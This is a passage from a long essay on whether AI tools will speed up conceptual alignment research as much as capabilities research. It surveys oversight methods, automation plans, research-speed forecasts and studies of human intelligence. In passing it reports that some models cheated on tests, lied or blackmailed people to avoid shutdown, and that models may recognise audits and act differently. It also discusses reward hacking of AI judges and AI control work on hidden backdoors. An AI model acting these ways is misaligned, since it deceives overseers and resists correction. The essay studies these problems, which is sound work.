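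Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Anthropic's research on scalable oversight focused on hard-to-check tasks for a good part of 2025 without much progress. The team doesn't really know why. Its best guess is that reasoning doesn't help on the tasks for which it had reliable labels. If so, it had not found a fair test of its methods.

A simpler way to divide a judgement is to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a model score each item. Papers such as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no automatic check. A rubric can make scoring much more consistent, but it contains only what its author thought of. With a rubric for definitions of corrigibility, if the rubric's author had not thought of the persuasive agent, a definition which that agent satisfies could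 have received full marks.

### Training on expert ratings

Developers can also collect expert opinions and train a model to predict them. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers did this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, using objections from the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

The model rated objections from 0 to 9 without first writing out any reasoning. Its final rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gave to each. The training moved these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so it penalised near misses only slightly. This makes sense because the experts' ratings are uncertain too. The method needs only a rating from the expert, which is much easier to collect than a written explanation.

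The researchers split the data into training and test objections in five ways. The trained model ranked the test objections better than the original model every time, and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training would probably improve it further. In one of the five splits, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data and to 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used 262 objections instead of 343. Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 in a separate small test, but the researchers have not compared the two models directly after the longer training.

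The trained model improved mostly at recognising bad objections. On one set of test objections, it no longer gave very high ratings to any of the worst model-written ones. The improvement remained when the researchers had the objections reworded, so the model had not just memorised phrases. They accept that the model could still be using a superficial clue that rewording doesn't remove.

I think the small amount of data is the most interesting part. A few hundred ratings can't teach a model much philosophy, so Qwen probably already had much of the ability but wasn't using it well. That is evidence against a strong version of the first premise, that AI will stay bad at conceptual reasoning because nobody can mark millions of practice answers. Leike similarly suggests training models on examples of good research judgement if they turn out to lack it.

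But the judge learned only to predict a few experts' ratings of existing objections. The researchers would next use it to train another model to write better arguments, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem. After thousands of rounds of training against the judge, a model might find arguments that the judge overrates, and people would again have to check the arguments themselves.

Expert ratings are also useful only for work the experts can judge. Bentham's Bulldog suggests getting past this limit in steps. People can often recognise philosophy that is better than their own, so they could help train an AI slightly better than themselves, which could then judge a slightly better one, and so on. But each AI might inherit the mistakes of its judges. If the first human raters all undervalued a certain kind of argument, the later AIs might too, and by then people might not understand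 the work well enough to notice.

### Carlsmith's plan to automate experiments first

More research could improve all these methods, and Carlsmith wants AI to do much of it. People would first automate empirical alignment research, then use a large amount of that research to test ways of supervising AI on conceptual questions. The aim is an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith, following Leike, calls this an alignment MVP (minimum viable product).

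Carlsmith suggests experiments that could measure how well these supervision methods work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the AI's help. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether debate helps people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, which would give some evidence about how it will do on problems people can't check.

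People could also study how an AI produces its work. A police officer might believe a detailed alibi partly because few suspects could invent one so consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. So the officer has to know something about the suspect as well as the story. Carlsmith hopes that experiments on AI behaviour and on models' internal workings will provide similar knowledge about AIs.

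The first step of the plan already looks partly achievable. In both of the Anthropic experiments described earlier, agents beat the human results on alignment problems that had a good metric. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because they could use a benchmark to determine whether a fix worked, which avoids the errors of human judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

If the rest of the plan works, the fourth premise becomes much weaker. Carlsmith hopes to get that far without major conceptual advances, partly because of a comparison with engineering. Engineers needed a deep understanding of physics to build rockets and nuclear reactors, but they could test most of that understanding. Carlsmith acknowledges that an alignment MVP might require major conceptual advances.

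Bowkis and colleagues recommend some experiments very similar to Carlsmith's, such as testing supervision methods on problems that experts can check but other people can't. They disagree with him more about how much confidence the results would justify than about what to do. These experiments need a right answer that somebody knows. A method that helps physicists with string theory might still fail on the question of what counts as accepting correction, and the string theory experiment wouldn't reveal that failure. For now, researchers can also test their methods reliably only on AIs weaker than people.

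I think this reply is a good reason not to treat the plan as proof of safety, but not a good reason to expect the plan to fail. People often rely on methods they could test only in similar cases. But someone has to judge how similar the cases are, and Carlsmith accepts that the final argument for an AI's safety will be at least partly conceptual.

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI reliable at work that is hard to evaluate, such as planning business strategies and designing products. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. But companies might do this by training AI on measurable tasks until its general ability carries over to everything else. By then it could also be capable enough to be dangerous. So even if AI's dependence on feedback is temporary, it could last through the years when alignment researchers most need help.

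### Leike's case that alignment looks solvable

Leike is more optimistic because existing methods have worked well. In early 2025 several new models cheated on tests or lied, and many would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Its newest model in November, Claude Opus 4.5, did much better on these audits than its models from May. Fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated one group of failures, including blackmail.

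A model might do well on an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for this and found a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. Removing the data made the model less aware of tests, and the model also behaved better. Leike's best guess is that recognising tests explains only a small part of the progress.

Like Carlsmith, Leike thinks people only need to build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They should be able to understand its work, because it would be doing their job at about their level. That has been true so far. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them.

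Leike also expects AI to need less research judgement than people do. Agents could try a great many ideas, including bad ones, keep the interesting results and repeat those experiments to confirm them. Decisions that depend on such judgement also take up only a very small part of alignment researchers' working time, so on this view the conceptual bottleneck is real but affects little of the work.

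Researchers mostly agree about how present models behave but disagree about what that implies for later ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, in which an Anthropic researcher takes a more pessimistic view, also describes most present models as pretty well aligned. Leike says alignment today is "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce, and he considers the problem unsolved for models whose work people can't understand. The cheating that Bowkis and colleagues cite came from models released after Leike wrote, so progress on the audits had not removed every failure of this kind.

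A commenter on Leike's essay argued that people can't keep research judgement for themselves while agents do the rest, because an agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. Agents make far too many of these decisions for people to check, and copies of one model may make the same poor ones. Most of these decisions probably don't matter, and people can still review important results, but only those that agents bring to their attention.

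Leike's point about time is a good one about speed. If judgement takes 5% of researchers' time and agents do everything else almost instantly, research could still go up to 20 times as fast. His point is less relevant to safety. A team might need only an afternoon to decide that its tests are good enough to deploy a new model, but if the decision is wrong, many more experiments of the same kind would not have helped.

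## Whether capabilities research really gains more from AI than alignment does

Premise 2 is that capabilities research is easier to check than conceptual alignment research. Even if that is true, AI tools might not speed up capabilities research more, because research can also be limited by access to chips. A capabilities team with a perfect benchmark and many promising ideas might still spend most of the year waiting for chips to test them on, whereas an alignment theorist has no benchmark but needs hardly any chips.

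### Ten research areas and seven factors

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner (2026) tried to weigh several of these things together. Wehner predicted the order in which AI would speed up ten areas of AI research tenfold, five in safety and five in capabilities. "Safety" here is a little broader than alignment, because it includes tests for dangerous capabilities as well as AI control, which aims to get useful work out of an AI even if it is misaligned.

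Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers where AI should help more. The two heaviest factors were the quality of feedback and whether progress depends on labour or on computing power ("compute"). An area that needs little compute gets a high rating, because extra labour from AI can speed it up without more chips. The others were whether the work is engineering or new insight, how short the tasks are, how much AI companies want to automate the area, how little a scheming AI could damage it, and how much training data exists. An area's score is a weighted average:

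score = (2.5 × feedback + 2.5 × compute + 1.5 × engineering + 1 × task length + 0.5 × incentive + 0.4 × scheming + 0.2 × data) ÷ 8.6.

| Area | Feedback | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Alignment theory | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |
| Scalable oversight | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| AI control | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
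| **Safety average** | 3.43 | 8.07 | 5.21 |
| Pretraining algorithms | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Post-training methods | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Data generation | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Agent scaffolding (software that turns a model into an agent) | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training and running efficiency | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| **Capabilities average** | 7.50 | 4.45 | 6.45 |

Wehner concludes that most capabilities areas will reach the tenfold speedup before safety research does. Alignment theory, the area closest to conceptual alignment research, has the lowest score. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, where a model learns to predict text, is the exception among capabilities areas. It needs so much compute that three safety areas score higher.

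These numbers average Wehner's own judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, weighted five to three. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and skimmed some papers and AI-written reports from each area. The two decimal places come from the averaging, and nobody can rate a field that precisely. The scores also don't measure speed, so an area that scores 6 won't necessarily speed up twice as much as one that scores 3, and dividing one average by the other would not give the differential effect.

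### What happens when the weights change

Wehner published every rating, so anyone can redo the calculation with other weights.

| Version | Capabilities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.45 | 5.21 |
| Without feedback | 6.02 | 5.94 |
| With double weight on compute | 6.00 | 5.85 |
| Without compute | 7.27 | 4.03 |
| Without scheming | 6.34 | 5.40 |

Without feedback, the difference between the two averages almost disappears, because feedback contributes 1.18 points of the original 1.24-point gap. But compute reduces the gap by 1.05 points, nearly cancelling feedback, so the gap is also about equal to the sum of the smaller factors: engineering (0.38), scheming (0.34), company incentives (0.30) and data (0.08). Someone who agreed with Wehner about feedback but thought compute mattered twice as much would expect the two fields to gain about equally.

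Scheming is the least certain of the smaller factors, because nobody knows whether the AIs that do this research will scheme. Wehner halved its weight for this reason. Leaving it out makes the gap smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

The formula is also flawed because a weighted average lets a good rating on one factor make up for a bad one on another. Alignment theory gets the maximum of 10 for compute, which supplies 2.9 of its 4.04 points. But not needing chips doesn't help a theorist who can't tell whether an AI's argument is right. If poor feedback is a real bottleneck, even 4.04 is too high. Pretraining's score has the same problem, since excellent feedback doesn't help a team that can't run the experiment. A better model would treat each factor as a possible limit on the whole, and would probably give both alignment theory and pretraining low scores.

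One commenter suggested that Wehner had left out how useful a large quantity of mediocre work is to each field. Many mediocre ideas for pretraining are of little use, but researchers in AI control need many examples of an AI trying to hide a backdoor in a program, and even examples that would fool only an amateur help. Wehner agreed and thought that tests for dangerous capabilities would benefit too.

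Wehner is most enthusiastic about safety researchers building tools to automate their own work, but also advises them to reframe more of their problems as improving a measurable score, as Anthropic did in its experiments with automated alignment researchers. The ratings give a rough idea of how much this could help. If the four safety areas other than theory had feedback as good as the capabilities average, the safety average would rise from 5.21 to 6.04. That is most of the way to 6.45, but alignment theory would still score 4.04.

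### Waiting for chips

A great deal therefore depends on how much a lack of compute slows capabilities research. The clearest older evidence is in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast. Labour would increase 900-fold, while the supply of chips would grow only at its usual rate. The five guessed that progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

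Most of the researchers expected the main limit to be the time it takes to run experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments. Small experiments might not solve this, because some techniques work only at a large scale. One researcher doubted that training on human feedback would have improved GPT-2, although it worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

They disagreed about how much clever planning could get out of the same chips. One thought people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case an AI that picked more of those would help a lot.

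A formula that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has used makes the limit easier to see:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In the formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. With 900 times the labour and no extra compute, progress would be about 42 times as fast, well above the 2 to 20 times that the five researchers guessed. Matching their guesses would require an exponent on labour between about 0.1 and 0.44. If their guesses are right, compute limits progress more than the formula implies, at least when labour increases that much.

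Suppose that conceptual alignment research needs no chips, and that 50% more labour produces 50% more progress. By Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to multiply the labour in capabilities research by about 2.1 to achieve the same 1.5-fold speedup. AI tools could therefore help an individual capabilities researcher much more than an alignment theorist without speeding up capabilities research as a whole more than alignment research.

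But companies can buy more chips, and Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. If labour and compute both rise by a factor of 2.1, so does progress.

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes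 about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) also reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

This counts against the idea that a shortage of chips has already made extra labour nearly useless to AI companies, but it is hard to evaluate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli also disputes the 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration. But companies also use compute to test ideas, and Tadepalli calculates that counting the growth in this research compute brings AI's share below half. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made the work roughly 1.8 times as fast, compared with less than 1.5 times if its share is below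 half.

Both numbers are fairly close to the 1.5 to 2 times speedup that the parameter decomposition researcher expected from AI tools in partly conceptual alignment work. The similarity may mean little, because the researcher was making a forecast about one project and METR was comparing Anthropic with a period when its staff already used AI. METR's figures also cover only the capabilities side of the comparison, since they measure how fast models improve and not how fast people learn to align them.

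In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Both can be true because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

It is much less clear what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also by Tadepalli, models AI research with a fixed amount of compute and human labour. Progress kept accelerating by itself in 49% of the simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run for the same work, and the data on this are poor. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers the interviewees' worry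 that some improvements help only in very large training runs. Davidson agrees that this would slow progress, but expects the effect to be small.

Compute limits could also be tightened deliberately. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to slow AI progress by restricting the compute that companies use for capabilities, and treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Under such a limit, extra AI labour would help capabilities research less, while alignment theorists could go on using AI as before. The same tools would then speed up alignment research more relative to capabilities research.

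### When the tests themselves take months

Capabilities researchers may also lose some of their good feedback. A commenter on Wehner's forecast argued that they can now learn a lot by running a model on tasks that take minutes or hours, but that this will stop working as models improve. Once a model can do nearly everything that takes a week, only longer tasks are informative, and a team has to wait for the model to finish one to learn whether a change helped. Otherwise, the team can put a lot of effort into making the test faster, or use a shorter substitute and hope that it predicts results on the full task.

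The commenter made exceptions for efficiency and pretraining research. Efficiency researchers try to make the same model cheaper, so they don't have to keep measuring what it can do. Pretraining researchers can instead use loss, a quick measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect what the model later learns from reinforcement learning, so it can't replace long tests of an agent's work.

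There are signs that this has begun. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Another commenter thought the problem might not slow companies down for a while, because better pretraining alone could produce models that handle tasks of one to three months. That commenter expected training data to start running out in the early 2030s.

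Wehner's ratings allow a rough estimate of how much the objection matters. If slow tests reduced the feedback rating of the three exposed areas (post-training, data generation and scaffolding) to the safety average of 3.43, the capabilities average would fall from 6.45 to 5.83, which would halve the gap. This assumption favors the objection, since slow feedback is still better than none.

It also assumes that alignment research keeps the feedback it has. The first commenter thought it largely would, because many alignment tests are short. A single reply can show whether a model flatters its user, for example. The direct test of alignment would take very long, but it was too dangerous to run anyway. Still, alignment researchers will also need slow tests for the failures that Chen and colleagues expect to appear only in long runs.

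### Capabilities work without a benchmark

All five of Wehner's capabilities areas are ways of improving today's language models. A commenter pointed out that this excludes work like the invention of the transformer or OpenAI's early decision to bet on much larger models. Wehner agreed, and thought the forecast would be much less relevant if AGI comes from a different kind of AI. One of Forethought's interviewees expected a change as big as the transformer within 3 to 10 years.

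Before a change like the move to transformers, researchers have to decide which unproven idea deserves years of work, and they can't use a benchmark to choose. Capabilities researchers may therefore need the same kind of judgement as alignment theorists, and smarter people would be better at it in both fields. But capabilities researchers eventually find out whether they were right, because they can train a transformer and compare it with older designs, while a theorist who defines corrigibility has no such test. So the objection shows that capabilities research is harder to check than Wehner's ratings suggest, but not that it is as hard to check as conceptual alignment research.

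Even without a new kind of AI, companies have to decide what to measure. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a three-step model of AI research. Researchers find an improvement in small experiments, try it at full scale, and then hope that higher scores mean the AI is more useful. Suppose a change adds 10 points to a score in a small experiment, 60% of that gain survives at full scale, and half of the remainder is worth anything to users. The real gain is 3 points. An AI can learn to predict the first loss from experience, because every large training run shows how well the small experiments predicted its results. The second loss is harder to learn to predict, because the AI may be gaming the measurement, and only real use will reveal that.

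The model therefore assumes that AI's judgement about scaling improves six times as fast as its judgement about what is worth measuring. It predicts that AI will outperform the top human experts in February 2029, or in June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate. The factor of six is assumed rather than measured, so these dates are weak predictions. But they do show that a weakness in hard-to-supervise judgement could delay capabilities research by a long time, even if everything else is easy to check.

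*TasteVal* doesn't settle how large this weakness is, because its problems already had a score.

### Whether to improve AI's conceptual reasoning on purpose

If AI tools are less useful for alignment because their conceptual reasoning is weak, people could try to improve it, as Wehner recommends. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make a fuller case for this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They expect people to end up deferring to AIs, meaning that AIs do nearly all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors and also make the strategic decisions. An AI that people can safely rely on for this has to be broadly aligned, good at AI research, and good at messy conceptual questions.

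Greenblatt and Stastny also think it is safer to hand the work over to less capable models, so they want AI to become good enough at conceptual work sooner relative to when it becomes able to do very dangerous things. They accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable.

A critic replied in 2026 that alignment's bottlenecks are also capabilities bottlenecks. AI agents are bad at AI research partly because they form beliefs carelessly, reason poorly about messy questions and become unreliable when there is no right answer to check against. The same flaws make them bad at alignment research. The critic doubts that anyone can fix these flaws for alignment research alone. For example, telling a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models, which are much more capable in general.

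The critic's second argument is about work that AI can't speed up, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development or building technology to verify how countries use their chips. If better conceptual reasoning makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research 1.2 times as fast, the differential effect for alignment is 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. For a campaign that doesn't speed up, it is 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83. People who expect alignment research to succeed in time should therefore welcome better conceptual reasoning, unlike those relying on a pause.

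The critic also thinks lack of trust will delay a handover longer than lack of skill. Companies still can't reliably stop their models from flattering users or behaving dishonestly, and a model that is very good at alignment theory would be no use to a company that couldn't trust what it wrote. The skill may come with general progress anyway. So the critic would rather people worked on alignment directly, for example by making models less likely to notice when they are being tested. This is a preference about where to take risks, and the critic isn't confident that improving conceptual reasoning would do harm overall.

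Some people expect AI to speed up safety research a lot even without better conceptual reasoning. In the discussion of Greenblatt and Stastny's essay, one participant thought that AIs able to do a week of machine learning work by themselves, but without any really interesting ideas, could plausibly make safety research 5 to 10 times as fast if they were cheap and quick enough. Deferring to AIs requires much more, because the AIs would have to supply the ideas themselves.

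Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, takes a position between the two sides. Automating alignment experiments requires almost the same AI abilities as automating capabilities research. Cotton-Barratt says those abilities are coming anyway and sees no need to hurry them. But he thinks it would probably be good on balance to speed up conceptual research, which includes choosing what the experiments should measure, though he calls this "somewhat fraught" because it could also feed into dangerous technologies. Automating conceptual alignment research well would nearly solve the problem, since the same AIs could then work out how to automate the rest safely.

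The critic is probably right that the two fields share a bottleneck, but it may limit one more than the other. Alignment theory is almost entirely conceptual reasoning. In capabilities research, the benefit of better judgement depends on how much more progress a company could make with the same chips if it chose its experiments better, and Forethought's interviewees disagreed about this. If the gain is small, Greenblatt and Stastny's plan favours alignment. If a few well-chosen experiments produce most of the progress, a model with better judgement might help a capabilities team as much as it helps a theorist.

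The critic would reconsider if someone improved a narrow skill in a language model by a method that could not also improve other skills. Researchers could look for such a case in the open model that learned to predict experts' ratings of philosophical objections, by testing whether that training also made it better at ranking proposals for machine learning experiments.

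## Whether human intelligence carries over to problems without feedback

The third premise is that a more intelligent person is better at all hard thinking, including thinking about problems where no experiment or answer key will reveal a mistake. Supporters of human enhancement hope that intelligence carries over in this way. Critics of improving AI's conceptual reasoning fear a similar effect in AI, with the improvement spreading to capabilities research. Psychologists have studied human intelligence for more than a century, but mostly at school and at work, where somebody can usually tell who did well.

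### What *g* is, and what might cause it

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed *g* in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists estimate it with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlations. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence test scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as being good with words, and from chance.

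Hardly anyone disputes the correlations, but their possible explanations make different predictions about enhancement. The most common explanation is that *g* is a real property of each person's mind. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* explains that, on this theory, a person with a higher *g* performs better across many different tasks. If this theory is right and enhancement raises *g*, the third premise is very plausible.

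Another explanation for the correlations between test scores is that any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes. A vocabulary test and a pattern test might both require people to keep several possibilities in mind. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* calls this the sampling model and points out that the correlations would disappear if psychologists could make tests that each measured only one process. On this view, enhancement would help with philosophy only if it improved the processes philosophers use.

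Abilities might also help each other grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on tests of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took them again about a year and a half later. People who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and people who started with better reasoning improved more at vocabulary. A model in which abilities strengthen each other fit these results better than a model with a single *g*. If the first model is right, enhancing one ability in a child might also improve others, while the same enhancement might help an adult less.

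All three explanations are about why people differ, and differences between people do not always predict what happens when one person changes. Expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, but fitting a better engine to a car does not improve its brakes. Similarly, a method that raised IQ scores might leave other abilities unchanged.

Benson-Tilsen's argument depends on human intelligence carrying over to problems without feedback. *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes judgement, creativity and philosophical ability in intelligence, but Benson-Tilsen expects people to increase mainly what they can measure, which in practice is IQ. The essay assumes that IQ is a significant factor in the other abilities.

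### How well test scores predict performance at work

For about 25 years, the usual estimate of the correlation between mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in performance associated with differences in ability, about 26%. In *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), Schmidt and Hunter concluded that ability predicts performance better than any other trait, and better than experience.

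Recent estimates are much lower. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reduced the figure to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts it at 0.22, based on 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. At 0.22, ability accounts for only about 5% of the differences in performance.

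Much of the disagreement is about a single correction. Suppose an employer hires only applicants with high test scores. The employees will then be similar in ability, so ability can't explain much of the difference in their work, even if it would have explained a lot among all the applicants. Psychologists correct for this with the formula

corrected correlation = *rU* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among employees, and *U* is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. Hunter estimated that employees' scores varied only 67% as much as applicants' scores. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, cite a later estimate of 88% for the same tests. With Hunter's estimate, a correlation of 0.30 among employees becomes 0.42, and with the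 later one it becomes 0.34.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had almost never used the test to hire them, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Earlier researchers applied the large correction to these studies anyway.

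Critics reply that employers select for ability even when they don't test it. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that they do so through interviews and educational requirements, and that people move towards jobs that suit their ability. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, compared 649 correlations from four periods. The largest gap was between older data, where ability explained 42.3% of performance, and recent data, where it explained 2.6%. They think the main reason is that employers now demand degrees, which sorts people by ability before they apply.

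If so, the recent figures probably understate what enhancement could do. Employers want to know how much ability matters among people who might apply for the same job. Enhancement could raise someone's IQ by 50 points, more than most of those applicants differ from one another. But a correlation can overstate the effect of ability, because intelligent people often have other advantages, such as better schooling.

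### Whether prediction is stronger for complex work

Ability seems to matter more in complex jobs. Salgado and Moscoso found correlations with job performance of 0.50 in highly complex jobs, 0.44 in moderately complex ones and 0.32 in simple ones. The first figure should be the most relevant to research, but they used data that the US government had collected with one set of tests over about 40 years, mostly in the last century. Schmidt and Hunter's figure comes from studies that used the same tests, and Cucina and Hayes found in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that only 4% of those studies covered jobs that required a degree. These studies therefore provide very little evidence about scientists and even less about philosophers.

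Cucina and Hayes also find it odd that the estimates have fallen while American jobs have become more complex. If ability matters more in complex work, one would expect them to have risen. They suspect that the problem is how researchers measure performance. Salgado and Moscoso's results for moderately complex jobs show how much this matters:

| Measure of performance | Correlation with mental ability |
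|---|---|
| Grades in training | 0.64 |
| Tests on samples of the work | 0.55 |
| Instructors' ratings | 0.53 |
| Supervisors' ratings | 0.44 |
| Production records | 0.37 |

The differences can be even larger. Cucina and Hayes cite US Army research in which ability correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.65 with a broader measure of soldiering skill that included knowledge tests and hands-on tasks. They conclude that supervisors' ratings miss much of what makes people good at their jobs. Sackett and colleagues have another explanation. A soldier who has to repair a radio while an examiner watches will probably try as hard as possible for an hour, whereas a supervisor's rating also reflects effort and teamwork over many months.

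Both explanations could apply to conceptual alignment research. A theorist works for years without a test and depends on colleagues to judge the result. If more intelligent theorists did not get better ratings, it could be because intelligence didn't help them, or because their colleagues couldn't recognise better work. The lack of a reliable test makes it hard to do this research and to find out who is good at it.

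The evidence about learning is more favourable. Sackett and colleagues accept that ability is a very strong predictor of success in education and training, although nobody had yet checked whether the faulty correction affected those figures. Enhanced people would therefore probably learn existing mathematics, computer science and philosophy faster. That would be useful in alignment research, but learning faster is different from coming up with new ideas.

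### Achievement among the most able

The best evidence that extra intelligence keeps helping even at high levels comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971. Researchers gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for people several years older, because an ordinary school test would have been too easy to show which of them were the most able. They then followed the high scorers for decades.

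In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow described 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, 44% had doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans. Among people in the top 1%, those in the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more scientific work, than those in the bottom quarter.

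*Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé, 2020) found a similar pattern among former competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Even the weakest competitors are usually excellent at mathematics by normal standards. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5% more citations. If these percentages compound, ten extra points would correspond to about 29% more papers and 55% more citations.

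These results do not show that ability alone caused the later success. A child who gets an outstanding score may also get better teachers and a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaulé found that competitors from poor countries published 34% fewer papers than competitors from rich countries with the same score, so opportunity also mattered. An Olympiad score also reflects years of practice and a strong interest in mathematics. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, call the importance of mental ability for acquiring expertise a major controversy in their field.

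Most of these achievements are also in fields with good feedback. Mathematicians can check a proof, and engineers can test whether an invention works. The humanities are a partial exception. In 2007 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared the mathematical and verbal scores of 2,409 people from the same project. Those whose verbal scores were high relative to their mathematical scores were more likely to achieve something in the humanities, such as a doctorate or a book. So early test scores also predict success in subjects where answers are harder to check. But scholars in the humanities succeed by convincing other scholars, and greater intelligence might make them more convincing without making them right more often.

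### Philosophers and the order of questions

Philosophers are the obvious people to study, because they are trained to think carefully about questions that experiments can't settle. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities to judge pairs of moral problems, and varied which problem came first.

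One pair was about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the first version, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a person in front of it. People were more likely to judge the two actions alike if they had read about the push first. The order can't affect whether either action is right, so a careful thinker's answers should not depend on it. The philosophers' answers depended on it about as much as everyone else's. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, so some of them seem to have chosen a principle to fit an answer that the order had influenced.

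In a second paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had held a stable opinion before the experiment, were no less susceptible.

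This is good evidence that years of training don't remove a simple error when nothing in the work reveals it. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not compare more and less intelligent people. Philosophers are probably more intelligent than average, but so are the other academics who did equally well. The experiments also measured answers to short questions. A philosopher who spent months on a paper about the trolley problem would consider the two cases in many orders, so one who made the error in the experiments might still write a good paper.

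### Intelligence and bias towards one's own side

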